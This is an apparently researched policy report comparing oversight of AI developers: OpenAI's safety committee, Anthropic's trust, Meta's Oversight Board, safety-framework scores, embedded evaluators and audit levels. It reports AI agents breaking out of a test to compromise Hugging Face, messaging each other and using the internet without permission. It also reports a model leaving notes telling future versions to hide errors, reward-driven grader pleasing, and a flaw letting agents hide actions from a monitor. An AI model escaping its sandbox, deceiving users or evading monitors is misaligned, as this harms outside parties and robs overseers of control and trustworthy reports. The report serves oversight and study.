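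In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the preceding weeks from OpenAI's disclosures. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and the attack followed a few days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings.

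Even a well-informed committee might have been unsure of its powers here. The 2025 conditions expressly mention halting a release, but OpenAI had not released these models. The committee could probably have demanded that the tests stop, because it oversees model development processes and its right of approval covers the company's actions on safety and security. However, OpenAI has published neither the contract that grants this right nor its definition of a safety decision. After the attack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

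In September 2026 OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised. Neither report describes the committee as having a role in the decision. An overseer doesn't need to use a veto when a company stops by itself, so the episode is stronger evidence of how OpenAI's managers act than of whether the committee can overrule them.

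The committee's independence also depends on who sits on the two boards. In September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company. The nonprofit can remove the company's directors, but its directors would mostly be removing themselves from the company's board. Likewise, if the nonprofit and the company disagreed about how many staff the committee needs, almost the same people would be on both sides. OpenAI had appointed two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Not For Private Gain points out that Vélez and Vince both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. At the time of its assessment, OpenAI had until late October 2026 to find a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board.

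### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created, has no direct authority over models, but it can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. It holds this power through a single Class T share, which brings it no money. Anthropic intends the trust to have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They should have no financial interest in the company and should know about fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health, chairs the trust, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined it in October 2026, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

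loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an article on the forum LessWrong, sets out how the board worked in early October, before Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. The board had seven seats. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, Chris Liddell, a former White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat was vacant.

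The vacancy mattered because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. If the three directors the trust elected had wanted to delay a model and the other three had wanted to release it, Amodei could have decided in favour of release. Had the trust filled all four of its seats, its directors would have won by four votes to three. So the trustees can lose their majority by being slow to fill a seat.

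Even with a full board, the trustees can influence a release only through the directors. If they learned on Monday that Anthropic would release a model on Friday, and they thought it unsafe, they could not order the company to wait. They could try to persuade the directors and, if that failed, replace those they had elected. The new directors would then have to meet and instruct the chief executive, or replace him. The trustees cannot dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. This might be possible in four days, but it is a drastic way to get a short delay. As far as is publicly known, the trust has used its power only to make appointments.

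Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, but their directors also have different duties. Anthropic's directors must balance the interests of stockholders, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its public purpose. OpenAI's directors may not consider stockholders' interests at all in a decision about safety. A director elected by Anthropic's trust could therefore believe that a delay would be safer and still properly consider its cost to investors.

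Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so it is harder to find out who could take the trust's powers away. Under the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood in early October, shareholders could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shares. From this, loops infers that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the unpublished agreement. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, also criticize the trust's secrecy. They write that shareholders keep "little-understood powers" to override the trust, and they list the trustees' one-year terms among its shortcomings.

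Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale, filed in late October, describes the structure it plans to have afterwards. The seven co-founders will jointly hold a share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Employees will have a class of shares with votes on a few matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

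If he is right, the trust protects Anthropic's mission mainly from outside investors, and much less from the founders when their staff agree with them. At OpenAI in 2023, the chief executive and employees undid the board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's founders and employees would have a legal way to get the same result.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a sound corporate governance body but not an AI safety body. The appointment of people with experience in global health, business and government partly supports his view. But The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that two of the directors the trust elected, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's new safety and risk committee. The trustees' choices therefore do affect who oversees safety.

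Because the trust controls the election of most directors, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. This exempts it from the requirement that only independent directors sit on the committee that nominates directors, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust should become more powerful once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, and Mowshowitz expects it to run the company then.

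### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched its Oversight Board in 2019 after several crises over content on its platforms. The board has a much longer public record than the bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic, although most of it has nothing to do with AI. In July 2026 it had 20 members from various countries and professions, according to the Oversight Board (2026).

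The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not. Suppose Meta's software mistakes a photograph of an injured protester for a celebration of violence and removes it, and the person who posted it appeals. If the board takes the case, it can order Meta to restore the photograph. It can also recommend that Meta adjust the software to stop removing thousands of similar pictures. That change would help many more users, but while Meta must respond publicly to the recommendation, it can reject it.

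Yoshino and Lemos report that by July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Particle's *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years*, which summarizes the board's own five-year review, says that Meta has upheld the board's rulings on cases. This is a better record of compliance than anyone can yet document for OpenAI's committee, because the public can read each ruling and check whether Meta has restored the post.

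By the board's count, Meta has adopted about 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part. The board has an interest in appearing influential, and its figure does not separate full from partial adoption. The figure also gives a clearer message to users the same weight as a change to the rules on hate speech. If Meta accepted nine small recommendations and rejected one that would have cost it a great deal, the rate would be 90 percent.

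Turner (2026) reports in Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, though a response may be a refusal. She also describes a recommendation that had a measurable effect. At the board's suggestion, Meta began telling more users when it had removed their posts after a government reported them under local law. The rate of these notifications rose over one year by 9 percent on Facebook and 16 percent on Instagram.

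In January 2025 Meta made policy changes that mattered much more. It announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with notes written by users, and it relaxed its rules on hateful speech. In April the board criticised the changes as hasty, according to Improve the News' *Meta's Oversight Board Voices Concern Over Content Policy Changes*. It could only criticise them, because its binding power covers individual posts and Meta had changed the rules for all posts. Later that year Meta did seek the board's advice on how to introduce user-written notes in other countries.

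Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take back what it has paid in, which protects the members from retaliation over a particular ruling. But it does not have to pay again when the money runs out, so the board faces a similar problem to an auditor whose client may not renew the contract, though over a longer period.

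By 2026, Meta seemed to be reconsidering its relationship with its Oversight Board, Engadget reported in *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. AInauten mentioned dwindling investment in its summary of the article. The board had taken formal steps towards also working for other companies, which would bring new income, but Meta had so far declined to proceed. Meta also influences what the board may review. For example, before the board could start reviewing suspensions of whole accounts in 2026, it expected Meta to refer the first case.

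### Should AI developers copy Meta's board?

Some of the board's members think AI companies need something similar. Yoshino and Lemos argue that legislation is necessary but too slow, and that companies should meanwhile set up bodies that decide specific questions and publish their reasons. They say effective oversight needs independent and representative overseers, standards the company cannot change for its own convenience, and openness about decisions and the company's replies. At a minimum, they want such a body to have irrevocable funding and a clear remit that includes a duty to act. Its members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for good cause. The company would have to respond publicly to binding decisions and advice.

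These requirements address gaps at the AI companies. OpenAI's committee does not publish its decisions, and Anthropic's trust does not publish the agreement that defines its powers. Yoshino and Lemos also cite their colleague Suzanne Nossel, who objects that nobody can enforce the "constitution" Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and that it gives Claude's users no rights. An outside body that heard complaints under such a document would at least provide a way to enforce it.

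On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board addressed AI companies directly in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). By then, some AI companies had told the board privately that they would be open to working with it, according to an unnamed source in Engadget's report.

The board and its members have something to gain from this proposal. A contract with an AI company would give the board more credibility, as Engadget noted, and a second source of income just as its only sponsor seems to be losing interest. Yoshino and Lemos disclose that they are members and concede that the board is far from perfect. Their interest does not make their argument wrong, but their assessment of how well the board has worked deserves the same caution as any institution's assessment of itself.

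The method used by Meta's Oversight Board may not suit AI. The board takes up a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives, and its decisions can take months, although it can choose to move faster. A wrongly removed post still has some value when it is restored three months later, but three months may be too long to wait if a developer has released a dangerous model. The board can also judge a post by reading it alongside Meta's rules and some context. To judge whether a model is safe, it would need test results, expert staff and access to the developer's internal systems.

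Yoshino and Lemos accept that moderating content and governing AI are different, but they think the principles for restraining private power apply to both. Their argument is more convincing for some decisions than for others. A board could hear appeals from people whose accounts an AI company has closed, or rule on whether a chatbot's answer to a suicidal user broke the company's published rules. Those are individual cases with a record that members can read. A decision to start training a more capable model is harder for a board to review, and a ruling made afterwards would probably be too late.

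Meta's experience in 2025 also suggests that a company may obey a board in 200 small cases and still make its largest decisions without it. An AI company that wanted to be bound on large decisions would have to list them in advance, as the conditions for OpenAI's committee do for model releases.

### What twelve companies have promised

Most AI companies have not promised anything as specific as OpenAI or Anthropic has. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the policies in which twelve companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. The companies had agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish these policies.

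The researchers, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into four groups of equal weight, one of which was governance. A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. It got 0 if its framework did not mention the matter and 100 if it met the highest standard. Saying that it "may consider" something scored lower than promising to do it. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three groups, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

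Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median was 18. Governance had the widest gap between what companies do and what their competitors have shown to be possible. The median there was 20 percent, but a company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would have scored 75. This suggests that the companies already know of better arrangements and have not adopted them.

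| Company | Board oversight of risk | Another oversight body outside the board | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
| G42 | 10% or less | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| Microsoft | 10% or less | 0% | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Besides OpenAI, only Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 percent for board oversight. Nine of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less. Anthropic scored low on this criterion because its framework names no board committee for risk, but it was the only company with a clear oversight body outside the board. Under the framework, that body's trustees receive the company's safety reports and learn of a decision to deploy a model before the company goes ahead. Meta pays for the Oversight Board but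 scored zero here because its AI framework gives no such body a role.

OpenAI's row supports the complaint that its committee lacks staff. A board committee with strong powers needs somebody to check what managers tell it, and in many companies internal auditors do this. OpenAI's framework did not mention internal auditors, and neither did those of six other companies.

External audits were more common but often limited. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised a yearly audit of whether it was following its framework. Anthropic promised a review about once a year that would check only whether it had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic wrote the required safety report before a release without checking whether the report's conclusion was correct.

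Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' documents, so a company with good practices would score badly if its document was vague, and a company could score well even if it broke its promises. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its framework had promised. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which got the best score for external audit. Some of the documents have since changed. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and the companies that signed the White House Accord that September promised to set up board committees.

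The researchers also looked for a commitment to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve companies scored zero.

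## What can embedded evaluators see, and what may they publish?

Two of the twelve companies SaferAI's researchers scored have since gone part of the way towards letting outside evaluators publish freely. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR nearly the same access as an employee and gave up the right to block its reports. In November OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four groups, including METR. Embedded evaluators see things they aren't allowed to disclose, so even with good access, they can tell the public only what the publication terms allow.

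### Why evaluators asked to come in earlier

In September 2026, Apollo Research gave three reasons why evaluators miss serious risks if they test only the final checkpoint, the saved copy of a model that a developer is about to release.

A developer's staff may use a model for months before its release. In that time, a model with unintended goals could set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company, or tamper with its successor's training, before any evaluator saw it.

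Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model. Suppose two developers run the same model internally. One monitors every system that uses it and has staff who respond to alarms at night, while the other monitors only half of its systems. An evaluator who tests only the model will get the same results at both companies.

A deceptive model that recognises tests could behave well in all of them and differently afterwards, as Apollo Research (2026) warned in May. Evaluators therefore want "white-box" access, which lets them study a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

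Some evidence supports letting evaluators examine training as well as the finished model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work in which Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour what the grader of their answers prefers over what the user asked for. Someone who tests only the finished model may detect such behaviour but will find it hard to tell which part of the training produced it.

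But OpenAI made the GPT-5.6 Sol discovery itself, so the discovery does not show that evaluators need to be outsiders. Apollo Research concedes that developers know more about their own training runs than outsiders feasibly could. But it argues that detecting a model that schemes against its developer takes different expertise from building models, and that an outside evaluator can concentrate that expertise and use it at several companies. This works only if several companies give the evaluator access. Apollo also argues that an outsider can read sensitive records and publish only the conclusion, which makes a developer's claims more credible without revealing its secrets.

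### How much an audit can prove

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for the confidence that such a conclusion deserves. They define a frontier AI audit as rigorous checking, by a third party with deep access to non-public information, of a developer's safety and security claims and practices. Their four AI Assurance Levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

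- At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. This was the best that anyone in AI was doing in January 2026.
- At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and can draw conclusions about risks across the company.
- At level 3, the auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted and examines the company's systems, processes and risks more completely.
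- At level 4, the auditor can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived it about anything important.

Suppose a developer claims to monitor all the AI agents that its staff use. A level 1 auditor might read the developer's description and test the monitor on one system. A level 2 auditor might compare lists of agents with the monitor's logs and ask engineers whether any agents run unmonitored. A level 4 auditor would also have to rule out that the developer had falsified the logs and coached the engineers.

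Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all developers of highly capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider levels 3 and 4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now. Depending on its scope, an audit might draw on model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews. They want every conclusion to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change, because an audit of an AI system can become misleading within days.

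Contributors to the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which OpenAI later admitted. These organisations stand to gain if developers accept the need for deep outside audits. But the paper also recommends accrediting auditors and creating a body to discipline them, which would restrict the same organisations.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. It announced this on 15 October 2026, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues unintended goals.

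Customer data, legally privileged documents and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. The company says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when they really matter to an assessment. The concern about competitors is reasonable, but withholding the architecture could become a serious problem if Anthropic adopted a design that made its models' reasoning harder to monitor, because METR would need to know about the design to assess the risk.

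METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it has defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the missing text. These terms followed some bargaining. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open.

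METR takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Individuals, charities and public institutions such as the UK's AI Security Institute support it.

METR has also criticised Anthropic publicly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development section of the company's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions, and other faults. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access five months later.

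Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that a bank, unlike Anthropic, does not choose its examiners.

### SecureBio and Accenture

Only METR has this kind of access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers. On the lowest, an evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs the company's approval to publish. On the middle tier, the evaluator gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can dispute in public. METR is on the top tier, which adds the access of an employee.

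SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is on the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

The third evaluator, Faculty, is Accenture's AI business. It plans to test models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended, among other work. The obvious objection to its independence is that Accenture has a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reported that the two companies had each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards.

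Even if its evaluation contract guaranteed the fee, Accenture would have a reason to keep Anthropic happy in order to protect their larger partnership. Managing Faculty separately might reduce this pressure, but Accenture's shareholders would still gain from the partnership. Anthropic has also described its partnerships other than the one with METR as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty, which has the largest business ties to Anthropic of the evaluators, may therefore also be less free to publish than METR, so a favourable report from Faculty warrants more caution than one from METR.

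### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had already tried embedding on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how the company monitored its AI agents. The two worked under escort and on devices that never left the premises, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes.

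On 16 November OpenAI announced the first phase of a larger programme that would give assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). These resources include training data, source code, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Each group's access depends on its own agreement.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developer's control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when staff use the models, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it. Apollo can inspect relevant code, data and training results, and can question copies of models saved partway through training. But OpenAI has limited the work to agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News reported that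 OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but not because it is unfavourable.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is due to begin a six-week pilot in early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI pays for computing but does not pay Transluce or its staff. It approves the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

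METR's first assessment is to cover misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. METR would set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on another assessment, which would cover monitoring. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) noted.

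The fourth group, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. According to the newsletter thezvi, this looks like contract work. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but helping to fix them leaves it poorly placed to judge them as an outsider.

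### Does either company have a veto?

Anthropic can withhold SecureBio's findings entirely by refusing approval, but it can redact METR's only within the redaction categories. Clubic's headline that Anthropic would be unable to silence its evaluators is therefore wrong about SecureBio, though accurate for METR within those limits.

Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The published terms support this objection on access. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. However, Transluce has editorial control of its report, and Apollo can publish conclusions that OpenAI dislikes. As the two groups describe their agreements, neither gives OpenAI a general right to stop a report.

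OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information" from a public report, and that phrase could describe nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Transluce does not state whether it may refuse such a request, but it expects that redactions could keep it from sharing some of the evidence for its claims. Anthropic's redactions, by contrast, must fall within categories that it fixed beforehand.

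Transluce also may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though evaluators had argued for embedding largely because of the risks from such models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted findings, which gives it an account that the company's managers did not write. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee.

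Apollo's attestation rule allows it to publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo has independent proof. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it can publish the finding, although OpenAI may ask it to redact the logs. If the logs are outside the agreed period, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

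This rule is sensible because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of what happened. An attestation also puts OpenAI on record, so it cannot later dismiss the finding as gossip. But the rule works worst for facts that only a witness can supply, such as a manager's instruction in a meeting to ignore an alarm. No log of the instruction exists, and the company whose conduct is in question decides whether to confirm it.

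All these reviewers can tell readers something about what is missing. This is an improvement on the summer, when METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report on their pilot but agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Under the November terms, both Apollo and Transluce can explain how restrictions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A long list of refusals would be useful even if outsiders could not see the documents.

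### What the companies pledged in September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and three of his former employees later described his commitment as one to "ongoing, employee-like access". The table compares each arrangement with that standard. The placements in the last column are this report's judgement, based on the published terms. Neither Brundage and colleagues nor the companies have made these placements.

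| Evaluator | Employee-like access? | Ongoing? | Can the evaluator publish freely? | Assurance level (author's judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Mostly, except for customer data, legal documents and architecture | Apparently, as the company describes no fixed term | Yes, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute | 2 |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | No, one chapter of a report | No, a single review so far | No, it needs approval | 1 at most |
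| Faculty at Anthropic | More limited than METR's | Still under discussion | More limited than METR's | Too early to place |
| Apollo at OpenAI | No, agreed claims, models and staff | Four months | Mostly, with redactions and the attestation rule | 1, with some features of 2 |
| METR at OpenAI | No, one training run first | Two assessments planned | Terms not yet clear | 1, with some features of 2 |
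| Transluce at OpenAI | No, by its own description | Six weeks, with a follow-up intended in 2027 | Only on released models, with redactions | 1 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access", undefined | Not specified | Some findings | None, since it mainly advises OpenAI |

METR's work at Anthropic reaches level 2 because the team can look beyond a single model to the company's practices, and can check what managers tell it against internal records and conversations. Apollo's placement below level 2 is more debatable. OpenAI selects the claims and staff in advance, so Apollo would find it hard to draw a conclusion about the company as a whole. But Apollo will see training records that outsiders rarely get, and someone who valued those records more than breadth could reasonably put it at level 2.

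OpenAI has therefore not yet delivered what Altman promised. In its announcement, the company tied the programme to the White House Accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. It did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge, as noted by thezvi, who thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord and welcomes it as a start.

OpenAI replied to critics that there are no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The second claim has some support, since Transluce and OpenAI already plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. But the lack of standards does not explain why OpenAI gave less access than Anthropic, which gave METR much broader access a month earlier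 under the same conditions.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. Apollo may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

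Employees had reason to be careful after OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. All three had worked with outside organisations or on the company's safety evidence. The following week Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that advise on safety at OpenAI.

Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that OpenAI was still developing its rules for that unprecedented inquiry, and that he had done his best to follow them as they stood. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that senior people at OpenAI supported this work, and that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive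 details before sharing documents.

Jasmine Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and says the IT department failed to remove her access after she asked it to. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information, a news site that had published an article about AI designs that are harder to monitor.

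The letter includes no statement of reasons from OpenAI. In it, the researchers deny leaking, improper contact with outsiders and improper access to email, but they may have been responding partly to rumours rather than to the company's actual grounds. OpenAI could have had a legitimate case, because a company has to be able to dismiss someone who gives away its secrets, even if the recipient is called a safety organisation. The letter is good evidence of how three well-placed employees understood the rules, but it does not establish whether they broke them.

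The dismissals can discourage other employees either way. An engineer who does not know why Korbak lost his job cannot tell which conversations with METR are safe, so she may answer METR's questions but volunteer nothing. The attestation rule adds to the risk, because asking OpenAI to confirm a statement may reveal who made it, especially if the company has approved only a few people to talk. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others, but such a request also names the person.

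Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help more with the engineer's problem than a written policy alone. Anthropic employees do not appear to need approval for each conversation, but they too depend on their employer's goodwill.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to give auditors less access. The November terms fell short of Altman's pledge, but that is weak evidence that the dismissals caused the shortfall. OpenAI might have offered the same terms anyway, because both companies had wanted control over publication to protect trade secrets.

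### How much can six people review?

METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six members each. Apollo's team is 3 percent the size of OpenAI's own safety staff of about 200. Over four months, the six will do the equivalent of two years' work by one person. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity just keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable.

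Small teams can still find real problems. In the METR and Redwood pilot, two researchers worked for about three weeks and found flaws that OpenAI then said it had fixed. Those findings are useful even if the researchers missed other flaws. If they had found nothing, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because there might have been flaws in places they didn't have time to check.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how easily evaluators could miss rare behaviour. Suppose six evaluators spend 80 working days only reading transcripts of AI agents at work, for eight hours a day at ten minutes each. They would read about 23,000. If one transcript in 10,000 shows dangerous behaviour, and the evaluators choose transcripts at random and always recognise the behaviour, they have a 10 percent chance of missing it. If the rate is one in 100,000, that chance rises to 79 percent.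 In practice they would read fewer transcripts, because they would also have to run experiments, interview staff and write the report.

Evaluators can search for suspicious transcripts instead of picking them at random, and they can use AI to do much of the reading. METR's investigators did this during their six days on site after the Hugging Face breach. According to Mother Jones, they acknowledged that their AI agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The reviewer's AI may also share the weaknesses of the AI under review.

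Hiring more people would take more money, but the arrangements that best protect independence involve no payment from the developer. METR depends on donors, and Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot. Accenture can use its commercial income to hire, but it has the conflict of interest that METR avoids. Developers can also outbid donors for the organisations themselves. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that thezvi cites, and Goodfire turned the offer down.

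Confidentiality also makes a small workforce less productive. METR's team at Anthropic works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it weakens Apollo's argument that an evaluator can build up expertise at one company and use it at the next. If the six team members at Anthropic discover a new way that monitoring fails, their colleagues at OpenAI may have to wait for the published report to learn about it.

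## Who investigates when an AI system causes harm?

Embedded evaluators look for problems before they cause harm. Once an AI system has caused harm outside the company, someone has to reconstruct what happened, often from records that only the developer holds. Three cases from 2026 went to different kinds of investigator. OpenAI invited a small team to study its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. An Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI about another agent's access to a health portal. Two regulators opened proceedings over sexualised images people had made with the chatbot Grok.

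### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face knew about the harm before OpenAI did. OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI to examine its agents, and a day later it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the attack, so the companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

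The disclosure came quickly, two days after the alert, but OpenAI had held relevant evidence for much longer. In May, an internal team had noticed that agents were leaving one another messages and accessing the internet without permission, and the warnings of late June and early July followed. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered.

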